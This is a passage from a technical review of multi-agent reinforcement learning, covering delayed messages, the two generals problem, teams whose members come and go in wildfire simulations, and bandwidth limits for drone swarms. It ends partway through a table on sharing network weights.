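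The enlarged state can be very big. Eight agents have 56 one-way links, each of which can carry five messages at once, so up to 280 messages may be in transit. Alves Neto warns that learning slows down as such histories grow. A theorist or a central trainer can use the enlarged state to analyse the whole team, but an independent learner can't see the buffer. It has only its own observations and the messages that have reached it, and its teammates' policies still change as they learn.

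### Gain and delay cost

Gao and colleagues compare a late message with no message and with a timely one. The communication gain is the improvement over no message:

gain = Qᵢ⁽⁺ʲ⁾(s̃, a) − Qᵢ⁽⁰⁾(s̃, a)

Both terms are agent i's expected future reward after the team takes actions a in state s̃. In the first term, agent i can use messages only from agent j, and in the second it can use none.

The second comparison is with the case where agent i receives what agent j knows now instead of what it knew several steps ago. The return loss Lᵢ is how much this would raise agent i's total reward, or zero if it would not. In the example with two landmarks, a report five steps old is worth 0.164 more than a guess and 0.336 less than a fresh report, so the delay removes about two thirds of the report's value.

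The return loss is hard to measure directly, so Gao and colleagues bound it by how much the delay changes the agent's choices:

Lᵢ ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ √(½ Δₜ) ]

- R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that the agent can receive in one step.
- γ is the discount, as in Q-learning. The fraction 2R_max / (1 − γ) is the largest possible difference between two discounted totals.
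- Δₜ is the information gap at step t. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the agent's action probabilities with the timely message and with the late one.
- √(½ Δₜ) is an upper limit on how much the probability of any action, or any set of actions, can differ between the two cases.
- E is the average over the episodes that would occur with timely messages.

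For example, an agent might go left with probability 0.9 after a timely message and 0.5 after a late one, and otherwise go right. Then Δₜ is 0.37 and √(½ Δₜ) is 0.43, slightly more than the actual difference in probability of 0.4. If a badly outdated message leads to the same action as a timely one, the gap is zero and adds nothing to the bound.

The first step of the proof is to write the difference between the two totals as a sum of differences at single steps. Each of these is at most 2R_max / (1 − γ) times the change in action probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that change to √(½ Δₜ).

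The bound is too loose to predict actual losses. In predator-prey, one of the test tasks below, Gao and colleagues used γ = 0.96 and measured an average gap of 0.09 for their method under the longest delays, counting all messages together. If the gap were 0.09 at every step, the bound would be about 265 R_max, although no agent can lose more than 50 R_max. In practice, the bound is useful for suggesting what to reduce during training. Gao and colleagues score each possible message by its gain minus an estimate of the information gap multiplied by a weight λ. Performance fell when they ignored the gap or weighted it too heavily.

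### Waiting, announcing intentions and forecasting

If message delays are shorter than a time step, an agent can wait for messages before it acts. *DACOM* (Yuan, Chung and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to choose the waiting time from the agent's observation and recent message delays. A longer wait brings in more messages but makes the agent react later. DACOM learns this trade-off with a critic, a network that estimates during training how good the whole team's actions and waiting times are.

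Yuan and colleagues tested DACOM with average delays of 10% to 90% of a step. In a predator-prey game, it scored higher than the other communicating methods at every delay. But once the average delay exceeded 70% of a step, it did no better than agents that didn't communicate, and below 10% it had little advantage over methods that ignored delay. A fixed waiting limit prevented the worst losses at long delays but cut off useful messages when delays were short.

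Waiting is no help when a message takes several steps, because the agent has to act in the meantime. Song and colleagues' method, CoDe, therefore sends information that should stay useful for longer. It works as follows:

1. The sender's network condenses its history into a list of numbers that represents its intention.
2. During training, a second network must predict the sender's next few actions from this intention. A further training term encourages the intention to change little from one step to the next.
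3. The sender transmits the intention, a summary of its history and a time stamp.
4. The receiver gives more weight to senders whose intentions match its own, and multiplies each weight by a discount for every step of the message's age.

The advantage of the report about the two landmarks over a guess shrinks in this way, to 0.8 times its previous value at each step. But CoDe discounts all messages at the same rate, even though some facts change faster than others.

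Song and colleagues trained CoDe without delays and then tested it with them. In one StarCraft battle, it won 89% of games when every message took three steps and 87% when every message took five, while the best of four other methods won 43% and 33%. CoDe came first on four of six maps with the three-step delay and on five with the five-step delay. On a map where delays varied around three steps, CoDe won 62% of games, compared with 59% without the age discount and 36% without the matching of intentions. Song and colleagues say CoDe struggles with more severe delays.

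In CDCMA, Gao and colleagues' own method, an agent requests messages only from teammates whose messages have a positive predicted score. Each of these teammates predicts its next few observations, encodes them together with its history, and sends the result. The receiver weights each message that arrives by its content and by the score predicted when it made the request.

In navigation, removing forecasting from CDCMA hurt performance more than removing any other part. In predator-prey, performance improved as forecasts grew to five steps, the longest possible delay, but ten-step forecasts did worse because prediction errors built up. Forecasts work when movement is regular, as when an agent heads steadily towards a landmark. They would not help with the two landmarks, where switches are random and the best forecast is the current status.

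In CDCMA, requests also arrive instantly and only the replies are late, an advantage that a real network may not offer. If requests travelled over the same links as replies, an agent would have to wait for two delayed messages instead of one.

### What longer delays cost

Gao and colleagues tested CDCMA on navigation, predator-prey and two StarCraft maps. In predator-prey, eight predators chase four faster prey, and each sees only the three nearest prey. On the StarCraft maps, a flying scout called an Overseer helps either two Roaches or ten Banelings find their targets. The average delay ranged from about 1.6 steps in the "easy" setting to about 4 in the "super hard" setting. They trained each method for 200,000 episodes under each setting, in four separate runs.

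The comparison included CoDe and a version of DACOM without its waiting network, which cannot handle delays of several steps. The other five methods, TGCNet, T2MAC, SMS, G2ANet and ATOC, choose which agents communicate or which messages to attend to, and assume that messages arrive without delay. The table lists the average result under the easy setting, then under the super-hard one. Rewards closer to zero are better.

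| Method | Navigation (reward) | Predator-prey (reward) | Roaches (% won) | Banelings (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDCMA | −1.70 → −1.89 | −0.93 → −0.97 | 88 → 63 | 92 → 73 |
| CoDe | −3.11 → −4.42 | −1.82 → −1.85 | 59 → 24 | 33 → 25 |
| DACOM, no waiting | −3.16 → −3.00 | −1.97 → −2.01 | 40 → 38 | 12 → 23 |
| TGCNet | −2.08 → −2.56 | −1.53 → −1.75 | 63 → 49 | 66 → 45 |
| T2MAC | −2.23 → −2.53 | −1.10 → −1.66 | 38 → 20 | 34 → 25 |
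| SMS | −2.57 → −3.04 | −1.46 → −1.78 | 48 → 41 | 13 → 0 |
| G2ANet | −2.24 → −2.94 | −1.17 → −1.85 | 45 → 34 | 45 → 27 |
| ATOC | −2.51 → −2.79 | −2.38 → −3.08 | 14 → 17 | 0 → 0 |

CDCMA had the best average on every task at every delay. In navigation, its score fell by 0.19 between the easy and super-hard settings, while the scores of the five methods designed for messages that arrive promptly fell by between 0.28 and 0.70. But on the Roach map, even CDCMA's win rate fell by 24 percentage points. A score that stays nearly the same or rises doesn't prove that a method copes well with delay, since the agents may be making little use of their messages.

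CoDe can probably perform better than these results suggest. Gao and colleagues programmed it themselves, and their version won only 3% of games on a third StarCraft map without any delay, where TGCNet won 84%. On the Baneling map, their version won 24% to 35% of games across the delay settings, whereas Song and colleagues reported 50% to 62% for the original with delays of three or five steps. The navigation results for Gao and colleagues' version also varied widely between runs.

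The comparison doesn't include a team that works without messages, so it shows which methods handle delay best, but not whether communicating still helps a team when messages take four steps to arrive.

### What independent learners can use

DACOM, CoDe and CDCMA all rely on centralised training. DACOM's critic needs every agent's observations and waiting times. CoDe trains its agents with QMIX, a centralised method. Training CDCMA requires the information the sender has when the receiver acts, which the receiver lacks because of the delay.

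Independent learners could still use parts of these methods. An agent can time-stamp its messages without any training, and it can learn to predict its own actions from its own records. Getting the receiver to understand the prediction is harder. If the message is a list of numbers from the sender's network, agents with separate networks face the problem Pina and colleagues found, that no learning signal reaches the sender from the receiver. A designer can avoid this by fixing the message format in advance, for example "I will be at landmark 4 at step 30". The agents then only need to learn when to send such a message and how much to trust it.

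### When a message may never arrive

Gao and colleagues assume that every message eventually arrives. Computer scientists use a story about two generals to illustrate what happens without this assumption. The generals' divisions are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have not agreed on a plan in advance and can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

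General A sends the message "attack at dawn" but does not know whether it arrived, and so waits for an acknowledgement. General B sends one, but then B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, set out a proof that no number of delivered messages can guarantee a joint attack:

1. If no message arrives, B does not know of the plan, so zero messages are not enough.
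2. Suppose k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the receiver must attack even if the last message does not arrive.
4. The last message therefore makes no difference and k messages are enough, which contradicts step 2.

The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that generals who are certain to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack. Each delivered message adds only one level of "A knows that B knows". If any message may be lost, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have without messages. Even if the generals may attack at different times, no protocol can guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually follow.

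Uncertain delay can also prevent common knowledge, even when every message arrives. Halpern and Moses consider a message without a time stamp that arrives either immediately or after ε seconds. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the two never reach it. A time stamp and a shared clock solve this, because ε seconds after the stamped time both know that the message has arrived. Gao and colleagues' agents act in step, which gives them a shared clock, and no message takes more than five steps. If one agent sends "go at step 25" at step 20, both can be certain of going together. If messages can be lost, time stamps cannot give them this certainty.

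Most teams can manage without certainty, and Halpern and Moses note that the generals can make a joint attack very likely. Suppose each messenger fails independently with probability 0.2. General A sends n messengers and attacks regardless, and B attacks if at least one arrives. A attacks alone with probability 0.2ⁿ, which is 4% for two messengers and 0.03% for five. If a joint attack scores 1, a lone attack scores −10 and each messenger sent subtracts 0.01, the generals average −1.21 with one messenger and about 0.95 with five, which is the best number to send.

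Repetition works this well only if the failures are independent. An enemy that blocks the only road stops all five messengers, just as a robot in a basement may miss every copy of a radio message. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes a method for the case in which an opponent decides beforehand which messages get through. Each general keeps a count, called an information level, that rises as the two hear from each other over r rounds. One general secretly draws a random threshold from 1 to r and includes it in the messages, and each general attacks only if its own level reaches the threshold. The two levels never differ by more than one, so the generals disagree with probability at most 1/r. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) proves that no protocol can guarantee a lower probability. Reducing the risk to 1% therefore takes 100 rounds against such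 an opponent, whereas three messengers are enough if they fail independently.

Navigation is more forgiving than a joint attack, because an agent that heads for an occupied landmark can turn back when the next report arrives. Suppose the teammate at the two landmarks sends a new report at every step, each report takes one step to arrive, and a fraction q of them go missing at random. The receiver uses the newest report it has, so a missing report only means relying on one that is a step older. On average, the receiver is right with probability

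½ + ½ · 0.8 (1 − q) / (1 − 0.8q)

When losses are scattered and the channel has enough capacity for constant reporting, the agents choose the right landmark 90% of the time if every report arrives, 88% if a fifth are lost and 83% if half are lost. But capacity is scarce for drones that share a radio channel, and constant reporting does not help a teammate that has left the team.

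## Firefighting teams whose members come and go

Research on teams with changing membership often uses a simulated wildfire on a small grid. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which firefighters stand at fixed positions and each fire has a location and a size. At each step, a firefighter sprays a fire within range or does nothing. The team earns 2ˢ points for putting out a fire of size s and loses 2ˢ if the fire burns out. New fires start at random or spread from old ones. A firefighter that runs out of suppressant leaves to refill and returns after a random amount of time.

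A system has agent openness if agents enter or leave while it runs, and task openness if tasks appear or disappear. The wildfire has both. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) also distinguishes absence, where an agent leaves and comes back, from turnover, where agents join or leave for good. A firefighter returning from a refill still knows the team's code but has missed recent updates, while a permanent replacement trained elsewhere may not know the code.

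### A model with a changing team

In a Dec-POMDP, the same agents act at every step. Jonathan Cohen, Jilles-Steeve Dibangoye and Abdel-Illah Mouaddib dropped this assumption in 2017 with the open Dec-POMDP. Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, write it as

⟨N, 𝓘, S, A, O, φ, r, b₀, T⟩

- N is the pool of all agents that might take part, and 𝓘 is the collection of groups from that pool that can work together.
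- S, A, O, r and T are the states, actions, observations, team reward and number of steps, as in a Dec-POMDP.
- φ(s′, o′, I′ | a, s, I) is the probability of the next state s′, observations o′ and active group I′, given that group I took actions a in state s.
- b₀ gives the probability of each starting state and group.

The model draws a new active group at every step, and only the members of that group act and observe. The draw can depend on what the agents do. For example, a firefighter that sprays now is more likely to be away refilling later. When an absent agent returns, it continues from the history it had when it left.

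This model lets agents come and go, but its set of tasks is fixed. Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues let tasks come and go too by writing the state as sᵗ = (xᵗ, Kᵗ), where Kᵗ is the set of fires burning at step t and xᵗ is everything else. The actions available to an agent depend on the state, so an agent cannot spray a fire that has gone out.

A solution to the model gives a policy to every agent in the pool, including those that have not arrived yet. The model therefore suits a fleet with one owner better than a team that strangers can join.

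### What it is worth to know who is present

A firefighter has to work out whether its partner is there before it can predict what the partner will do. Suppose two fires are burning. The large one is worth 4 points and goes out only if two firefighters spray it. The small one is worth 2 points and needs only one firefighter. Firefighter 1 can reach both, and its partner, when present, always sprays the large one. The table gives the team's total points from the two fires.

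| Firefighter 1 sprays | Partner present | Partner away |
|---|---|---|
| Large fire | 4 − 2 = 2 | −4 − 2 = −6 |
| Small fire | 2 − 4 = −2 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

Suppose the partner is present 60% of the time. If firefighter 1 has to guess whether the partner is there, its best choice is the large fire, which gives an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2 points. If the partner reports when it leaves and returns, firefighter 1 can choose the right fire every time, which raises the average by 1.6 points to 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4.

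*Decision-theoretic planning with communication in open multiagent systems* (Kakarlapudi, Anil and colleagues, 2022) presents a planning method in which agents weigh this kind of benefit against the cost of sending a message. In the paper's wildfire simulations, communication could improve the agents' plans.

Agents can also estimate who is present without exchanging messages. In *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems*, by Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues, each firefighter predicts whether the others have left or come back. Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, reduce the computation this takes in large teams by having each agent model a few peers and extrapolate to the rest. A fire that shrinks faster than one firefighter could manage is also evidence that a partner is helping.

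### Codes that strangers do not share

A report about who is present is useful only if the receiver can understand it. Suppose two groups independently settle on one-to-one codes that link n meanings to n signals, and all such codes are equally likely. Each signal then has the same meaning in both groups with probability 1/n. On average, a member of one group therefore decodes one of the other group's n signals correctly, however large n is. With ten meanings, that is 10% of the signals, no better than guessing. The probability that the two codes are identical is 1/n!, or about one in 3.6 million for ten meanings.

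Newcomers make a shared code less reliable even if everyone else knows it perfectly. If 20% of a large population are newcomers who don't know the code, the chance that two randomly chosen agents both know it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. For a random team of five, the chance that all of them know it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even slow turnover can produce this many newcomers. If 1% of the agents are replaced each day and a newcomer takes 22 days to learn the code, about 20% don't know it at any given time, since 1 − 0.99²² ≈ 0.2.

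In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) measured how well separately trained agents understand each other. In their simplest test, five pairs each learned a code for five meanings, using ten possible signals. Partners that had trained together understood each other 97% of the time. When the researchers paired senders with receivers from other pairs, the figure fell to 15%. A receiver that ignored the signal and always guessed the most common meaning would have been right 44% of the time.

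Independently learned codes become more alike when all agents face the same penalties for using particular signals. In a second version of the test, each signal used a different amount of energy, and training penalised senders for the energy they used. The best code then assigns lower-energy signals to more common meanings. Training pushed every pair towards this code, and agents from different pairs now understood each other 58% of the time.

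Bullard and colleagues also tried this with simulated robot arms that signalled by moving. They trained an observer on one group of senders and tested it on new ones. With ten meanings, it interpreted only 30% of the full movements correctly, less than the 34% it could get by always guessing the most common meaning. It reached 61% when it received only the amount of energy each movement used. Agents may therefore share a useful regularity without detecting it. The observer interpreted 56% of full movements correctly when the senders had first learned to move with little energy.

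A newcomer can also learn an established code from recordings. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Learning Translations*, trained a newcomer to replace one member of a team as follows:

1. The newcomer trains with practice partners in a simulator until they have a code of their own.
2. For each recorded message, the method works out what a practice partner would have sent after seeing what the real sender saw.
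3. From these pairs of messages, the newcomer learns to translate between the two codes.
4. In the real team, it translates each message it receives into its own code, and translates its own messages before it sends them.

In one game, three agents had to tell each other where their goals were. A translator trained on 100 recorded episodes replaced one of them, and the team did as well as before. A newcomer that only imitated the recordings did equally well at first, but its performance fell sharply when the recordings covered only part of the grid, while the translator's did not. The method requires recordings of both what each sender saw and what it sent, and someone listening from outside the team would not have both. The recordings also go out of date if the team is still changing its code.

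### Published codes and varied partners

Designers can avoid these problems by publishing a fixed protocol. If every firefighter arrives knowing that signal 3 means "gone to refill", all pairs share the code, instead of 64%. Cope and McBurney compare this to passers-by on a London street who can coordinate to help an injured person because they all speak English. The calculation about newcomers therefore counts only against codes that agents invent for themselves. However, a fixed protocol can express only what its designers thought of, so a code for fires and refills has no signal for a blocked road.

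Training with varied partners helps in a different way, because an agent can learn to pick up new codes quickly. It still can't know in advance what a new partner's arbitrary signals mean. Even after meeting a thousand random codes, it decodes the first signal from its next partner correctly with probability 1/n. If it sees each signal together with its meaning, and ten meanings are equally common, it needs about 19 examples on average to learn a one-to-one code. It has to see only nine of the ten signals, because the last must have the remaining meaning. Bullard and colleagues' observer could interpret unfamiliar senders without such examples because a given signal took the same amount of energy whoever sent it.

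### What newcomers cost when communication is perfect

A newcomer can cause losses even if everyone understands it. Xu (2026), in *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems*, studies teams whose current members can all exchange information. In each round, the team chooses one of several options. Each agent has its own average reward for each option and has to learn it by trying. The best option has the highest total average reward across the current members. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts.

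Suppose two members average rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 from option 1, and 0.6 each from option 2. Option 1 is better, with a total of 1.4 against 1.2. A third agent then joins that averages 0.2 from option 1 and 0.7 from option 2. Option 2 is now better, with 1.9 against 1.6, although nobody's rewards have changed. If the newcomer wrongly expects 0.5 from each option, the team estimates 1.9 for option 1 and 1.7 for option 2, so it chooses option 1 and averages 0.3 less than it would have from option 2.

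Xu calls a newcomer's largest initial error its pre-training error, P, which is 0.3 here. Regret is the total reward the team loses by not always choosing the best option for its current members. Xu proves that, under one algorithm, errors on entry add at most twice the sum of all the newcomers' P to the regret. Learning after entry adds more regret. In the worst cases, no algorithm that coordinates the agents' choices can guarantee an expected regret below half the sum of P. For 100 newcomers with a P of 0.1 each, the upper limit on regret from entry errors is 20, and the worst-case lower limit on expected regret is 5.

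In the worst cases, each newcomer stays for only one round, so its rewards affect which option is best before anyone can measure them. Messages cannot prevent the resulting loss, because the newcomer has no better estimate of its rewards to report.

Regret stops growing if one option eventually stays ahead by a fixed margin, as can happen when the population is large compared with the number of arrivals. Once the team's estimates are accurate enough, the algorithm chooses that option every time. Xu also shows that experience with earlier agents can help the team judge newcomers if an agent's known characteristics predict its rewards.

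### Credit for an absent firefighter

Departures make it harder to learn from rewards. When a reward arrives, a learner has to work out which earlier actions earned it, a problem called credit assignment. Saleh Abadi and Soh list assumptions behind the usual methods, including three that fail when agents join or leave for good:

- **The set of agents is fixed.** A central critic that has learned to value the work of three firefighters must suddenly value the work of two.
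- **Rewards are stable.** Spraying the same fire may earn less when no partner is there to help put it out.
- **Actions have traceable outcomes.** A firefighter may spray a fire and leave before its partner puts the fire out. The reward arrives while the first firefighter is away, and training may not connect it to the earlier spraying.

Temporary absence also makes these assumptions less reliable. When the agent comes back, its record has a gap.

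Saleh Abadi and Soh trained a deep Q-learner and MAPPO on a 3×3 wildfire grid for 160,000 episodes. Both earned less reward when agents came and went than with a fixed team, and less still when the fires changed. Both did worst when agents, fires and equipment all changed. Training with these changes was less steady and took about 1.2 times as long to settle.

Saleh Abadi and Soh attribute the lower rewards to faulty credit assignment. But openness also makes the task harder, because new fires start and firefighters spend time refilling, so even a team that assigned credit perfectly might have received lower rewards.

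### Central information during training

TANDEM addresses a problem with centralised training. During training, MAPPO's critic sees the full state, including how much suppressant each teammate has left. A firefighter cannot see this when it acts, so it may learn behaviour that depends on information it will not have. TANDEM therefore uses one critic in two ways:

1. The critic estimates the value of the situation from the full state.
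2. It makes a second estimate with the information that the agent cannot observe hidden.
3. From each estimate, training calculates an advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. Call the two advantages A_G (global) and A_L (local).
4. If the two have the same sign, training uses A_L. If they have opposite signs, it uses χA_G + (1 − χ)A_L.

The weight χ is tanh(−A_G A_L / M), where M measures how much the product A_G A_L typically varies. For example, if A_G is −2, A_L is 1 and M is 2, then χ is 0.76 and the mixture is about −1.3, so training makes the action less likely, although it looked good from the agent's own position.

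Saleh Abadi and colleagues compared TANDEM with six other methods that use centralised training. The three tasks were a search for hidden targets, sampling with noisy sensors, and the wildfire. Each task had two harder setups and a control designed to remove the difference between the critic's two estimates. TANDEM had the highest average score in eight of the nine setups. The table gives the wildfire scores.

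| Method | Closed (control) | Open | More open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANDEM | 48.0 | 290.1 | 306.6 |
| MAPPO | 42.4 | 251.5 | 315.3 |
| COMA | 19.7 | 284.5 | 290.5 |
| MADDPG | −13.4 | 181.8 | 202.5 |
| VDN | −20.3 | 79.2 | 41.6 |
| MAVEN | −9.8 | 40.5 | −60.0 |
| QMIX | −23.8 | −60.0 | −60.0 |

Scores can be higher in the open setups because new fires bring new chances to earn points. A score of −60 there means the team never put out a fire. MAPPO's lead over TANDEM in the more open setup was not statistically significant. Each method had only one training run, so some of the other differences may also be due to luck.

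Further tests make it less clear that switching between the two estimates explains TANDEM's success. Using only the local estimate lowered the score from 290 to 273 in the open setup but made no significant difference in the more open one. Using only the global estimate gave scores of 288 and 298 in these setups, about as good as the full method. In the larger search task, the global estimate alone did significantly better than TANDEM, scoring 9.1 against 6.9. TANDEM also beat MAPPO in the closed wildfire, where the two estimates are identical. Saleh Abadi and colleagues attribute that difference to the design of TANDEM's critic.

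These experiments test how far agents should rely on central information during training. They do not test whether messages help, because no team in the comparison can send them. The researchers also trained three methods that do not use centralised training with decentralised execution. Those results might have shown how independent learners cope with openness, but they are not in the published tables.

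### A policy without fixed places

An ordinary policy network has a fixed number of outputs, one for each action, so designers must reserve an output for every fire that might appear. PLATO instead scores each current fire, using the fire's own features and a summary of the agents present. The summary consists of the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of the agents' features, such as their remaining suppressant. PLATO also scores the option of doing nothing, then turns all the scores into probabilities. It does not need retraining when a fire goes out and its score disappears, or when an agent arrives and its features enter the summary.

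Saleh Abadi and colleagues trained PLATO with MAPPO and compared it with three other learning methods and several simple rules. On a 4×4 grid without openness, PLATO and two of the other learning methods tied at 12 points. In the hardest setup, fires spread and started at random, and firefighters had a lower chance of refilling. PLATO averaged 149 points there, compared with 74 for the best of the other learning methods and 81 for a rule that always sprayed the strongest fire.

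PLATO did not always transfer well to a new grid. After training on a 3×3 grid, it was the best learner in the hardest setup on a 5×5 grid. But after training on a 2×3 grid, it averaged only 14 points in that setup on a 4×4 grid, while a competing method, DICG, averaged 49.

The transfer tests changed the grid and the fires, but all the firefighters still used copies of one policy, so the tests do not show whether PLATO could work with a firefighter trained by someone else. PLATO also assumes that firefighters can fully observe the agents and fires. In a real wildfire, smoke and distance would hide some of them, and a firefighter would need radio reports to fill in the summary that PLATO uses.

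## Drones that share one radio channel

Drones on the same radio channel have to share airtime for their reports. Suppose N drones are searching a valley for a missing hiker. Ten times a second, each drone uses its neural network to summarise what it has seen as a list of 64 numbers, then broadcasts the list to all the others. Each step therefore involves N broadcasts and N(N − 1) deliveries. A team of 50 makes 2,450 deliveries per step, and a team of 500 makes 249,500.

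### Bits, airtime and calculations

A list of 64 numbers at 32 bits each is 2,048 bits long, so a drone that sends ten lists per second sends 20,480 bits per second. Fifty drones send about 1 Mbit/s in total and 500 send about 10 Mbit/s, before protocol overhead such as addresses and error checks. The total grows only in proportion to the number of drones because one broadcast reaches everyone in range. If each drone sent a separate copy to every teammate, 50 drones would send 50 Mbit/s and 500 would send 5.1 Gbit/s.

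On a 1 Mbit/s channel, 50 broadcasts take 102 milliseconds, but a new step starts every 100 milliseconds, so the drones would fall further behind with each step. Radio energy matters less, and Le, Chatzinotas and Vu (2026) leave it out of their model in *Cooperative UAVs for Remote Data Collection under Limited Communications* because flying uses so much more. They also point out that drones finish their tasks at different times, so making them all decide at once would require extensive signalling and force the faster drones to wait.

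A drone also has to process the messages it receives. Many networks do this with attention, which gives each message a relevance score and then averages the messages, weighted by their scores. Each drone computes N − 1 scores, so the team computes N(N − 1). Drones in the air divide this work among N processors, but a simulator that trains the whole team has to do all of it.

If each of N drones attends only to its k nearest neighbours, the team computes Nk scores. With k = 6, that is 300 scores for 50 drones and 3,000 for 500 drones. The swarm controller in *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026) attends to six neighbours, and each drone took 1 to 10 milliseconds per decision in swarms of 10 to 100 drones.

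Finding the nearest neighbours also takes computation. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Jensen and Goppelsroeder, 2026) modifies MADDPG, a method that trains one critic per agent on the observations and actions of all agents. It restricts each critic to k neighbours, so for N agents, the part of the network's computation that grew with N² grows with Nk instead. A simple search for neighbours still calculates N(N − 1)/2 distances, but each distance takes only a few arithmetic operations. In a task where agents cover landmarks, critics limited to two neighbours did as well as or better than full critics in teams of three to nine agents.

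Ignoring distant messages saves computation but no airtime, because a broadcast blocks the channel for every drone in range. To save airtime, drones must transmit at lower power, so that pairs in different parts of the valley can exchange messages at the same time.

### How much capacity each drone gets

In 2000, Piyush Gupta and P. R. Kumar worked out how the capacity of a wireless network changes as it grows. As Jaber and Andrews (2009), in *A Lower Bound on the Capacity of Wireless Erasure Networks*, restate the assumptions, n radios lie at random in a fixed area and each sends to a randomly chosen destination. The radios stay in place, relay each other's messages and all have the same range r. The channel carries W bits per second. A rough version of the argument runs as follows:

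1. A transmission blocks an area proportional to r², so about 1/r² transmissions can take place at once. Together they carry about W/r² bits per second over single hops.
2. A typical destination is a fixed fraction of the area's width away, so a message needs about 1/r hops.
3. The network therefore delivers about W/r bits per second, or W/(nr) per radio.
4. A shorter range raises this figure, but too short a range cuts some radios off. *On the Fundamental Relationship Determining the Capacity* (2012) gives the range needed to keep the network connected as about √(log n / n).

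Substituting this range gives a capacity per radio proportional to

W / √(n log n)

Going from 50 to 500 radios raises the total capacity about 2.5 times but cuts each radio's share to a quarter. Later work improved each radio's share to W/√n. *Throughput Scaling in Random Wireless Networks* (Josan, Liu and colleagues, 2007) attributes the improvement mainly to shorter hops, which cause less interference. These formulas describe how capacity changes with n, but the actual bit rate depends on the radios.

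The search team's traffic is different because every message must reach every drone. A drone can receive at most W bits per second from its N − 1 teammates, so each teammate can send at most W/(N − 1). This limit falls about tenfold as the team grows from 50 to 500 drones. If drones only need to reach a fixed number of neighbours, they can shorten their radio range as the team gets denser. Each message then takes one hop, and the capacity per drone stays roughly constant. However, 500 drones crowded around one landing pad and transmitting at full power still share one channel.

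In *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment*, Fan, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained drones that receive messages only from neighbours with a strong enough signal. These drones covered about 12% more targets than drones trained with MAPPO. Some of the gain may come from the network's design, which also includes attention to nearby objects.

### Smaller messages without a smaller policy

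Designers can also shorten the messages. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, give every agent a bandwidth budget β:

σ × c × d ≤ β

Here σ is the fraction of the team that receives each message, c is the number of message rounds per step, and d is the number of values in a message. With β = 8, an agent can send eight values to everyone once, four values to everyone twice, or 16 values to half the team once. On a single radio channel, however, sending 16 values takes twice as long as sending eight, no matter how many drones listen.

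Shrinking messages can make an agent's own decisions worse. In the communication methods CommNet and IC3Net, an agent sends the same list of numbers that it uses to choose its action. If a message can hold only eight numbers, the agent must also fit its own observations and memory into those eight numbers.

Canesse and colleagues' method, SLIM, separates an agent's internal representation from the messages it sends. One network turns the observation into a large representation, which goes to the agent's policy uncompressed. A second network compresses a copy into a short message. The receiving agent applies attention to the messages, and its policy uses the result together with the agent's own full representation. In tasks where earlier observations matter, the receiver also keeps all past messages.

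The experiments compared SLIM, trained with MAPPO, with four other methods at β = 64. In predator-prey, agents with limited vision must find a stationary prey. At the traffic junction, cars that cannot see each other must cross without colliding. In navigation, agents that cannot see each other must reach their own goals.

| Method | Predator-prey, medium (steps, lower is better) | Traffic junction, medium (% success) | Navigation (reward) |
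|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 12.6 | 97.2 | 0.81 |
| CommFormer | 14.1 | 96.0 | did not converge |
| TarMAC | 17.9 | 71.0 | 0.64 |
| IC3Net | 20.1 | 80.6 | 0.28 |
| CommNet | 24.8 | 77.0 | 0.49 |

Cutting the budget to an eighth raised the number of steps SLIM needed in the predator-prey task from 12.6 to 13.1. The other methods mostly lost more as the budget shrank. In navigation with 20 agents, SLIM earned a reward of 0.95 and TarMAC earned 0.02. TarMAC also keeps its messages separate from its policy, but they arrive one step later. The comparison did not include a team without messages, so it does not show how much reward the messages added.

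Canesse and colleagues acknowledge that the budget also leaves out packet headers, losses, delays and competition for the channel. The headers for two standard internet protocols, IPv4 and UDP, add 224 bits to each message. With them included, cutting a message from 64 numbers to eight reduces traffic by a factor of 4.7 instead of 8, and cutting it to one number reduces traffic by a factor of 9 instead of 64. Once messages are that short, drones can reduce traffic much more by sending fewer of them.

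### When sharing with everyone hurts

Sharing less can also help agents learn. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams*, placed three agents in a 10×10 grid of connected rooms. Agents 1 and 2 had the same goal and agent 3 had a different one. Each agent trained its own policy and critic. Instead of observations, the agents shared the weights θ of their networks:

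θᵢ ← (1 − α) θᵢ + α × (average θ of the agents that i shares with)

Du and colleagues compared five sharing rules. The table gives the average number of steps each agent took in successful episodes.

| Sharing rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 243 | 178 | 166 |
| With everyone, at any distance | 214 | 223 | 179 |
| With everyone in range | 219 | 174 | 171 |
| Same goal, at any distance | 126 | 101 | 166 |
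| Same goal and in range | 171 | 136 | 166 |

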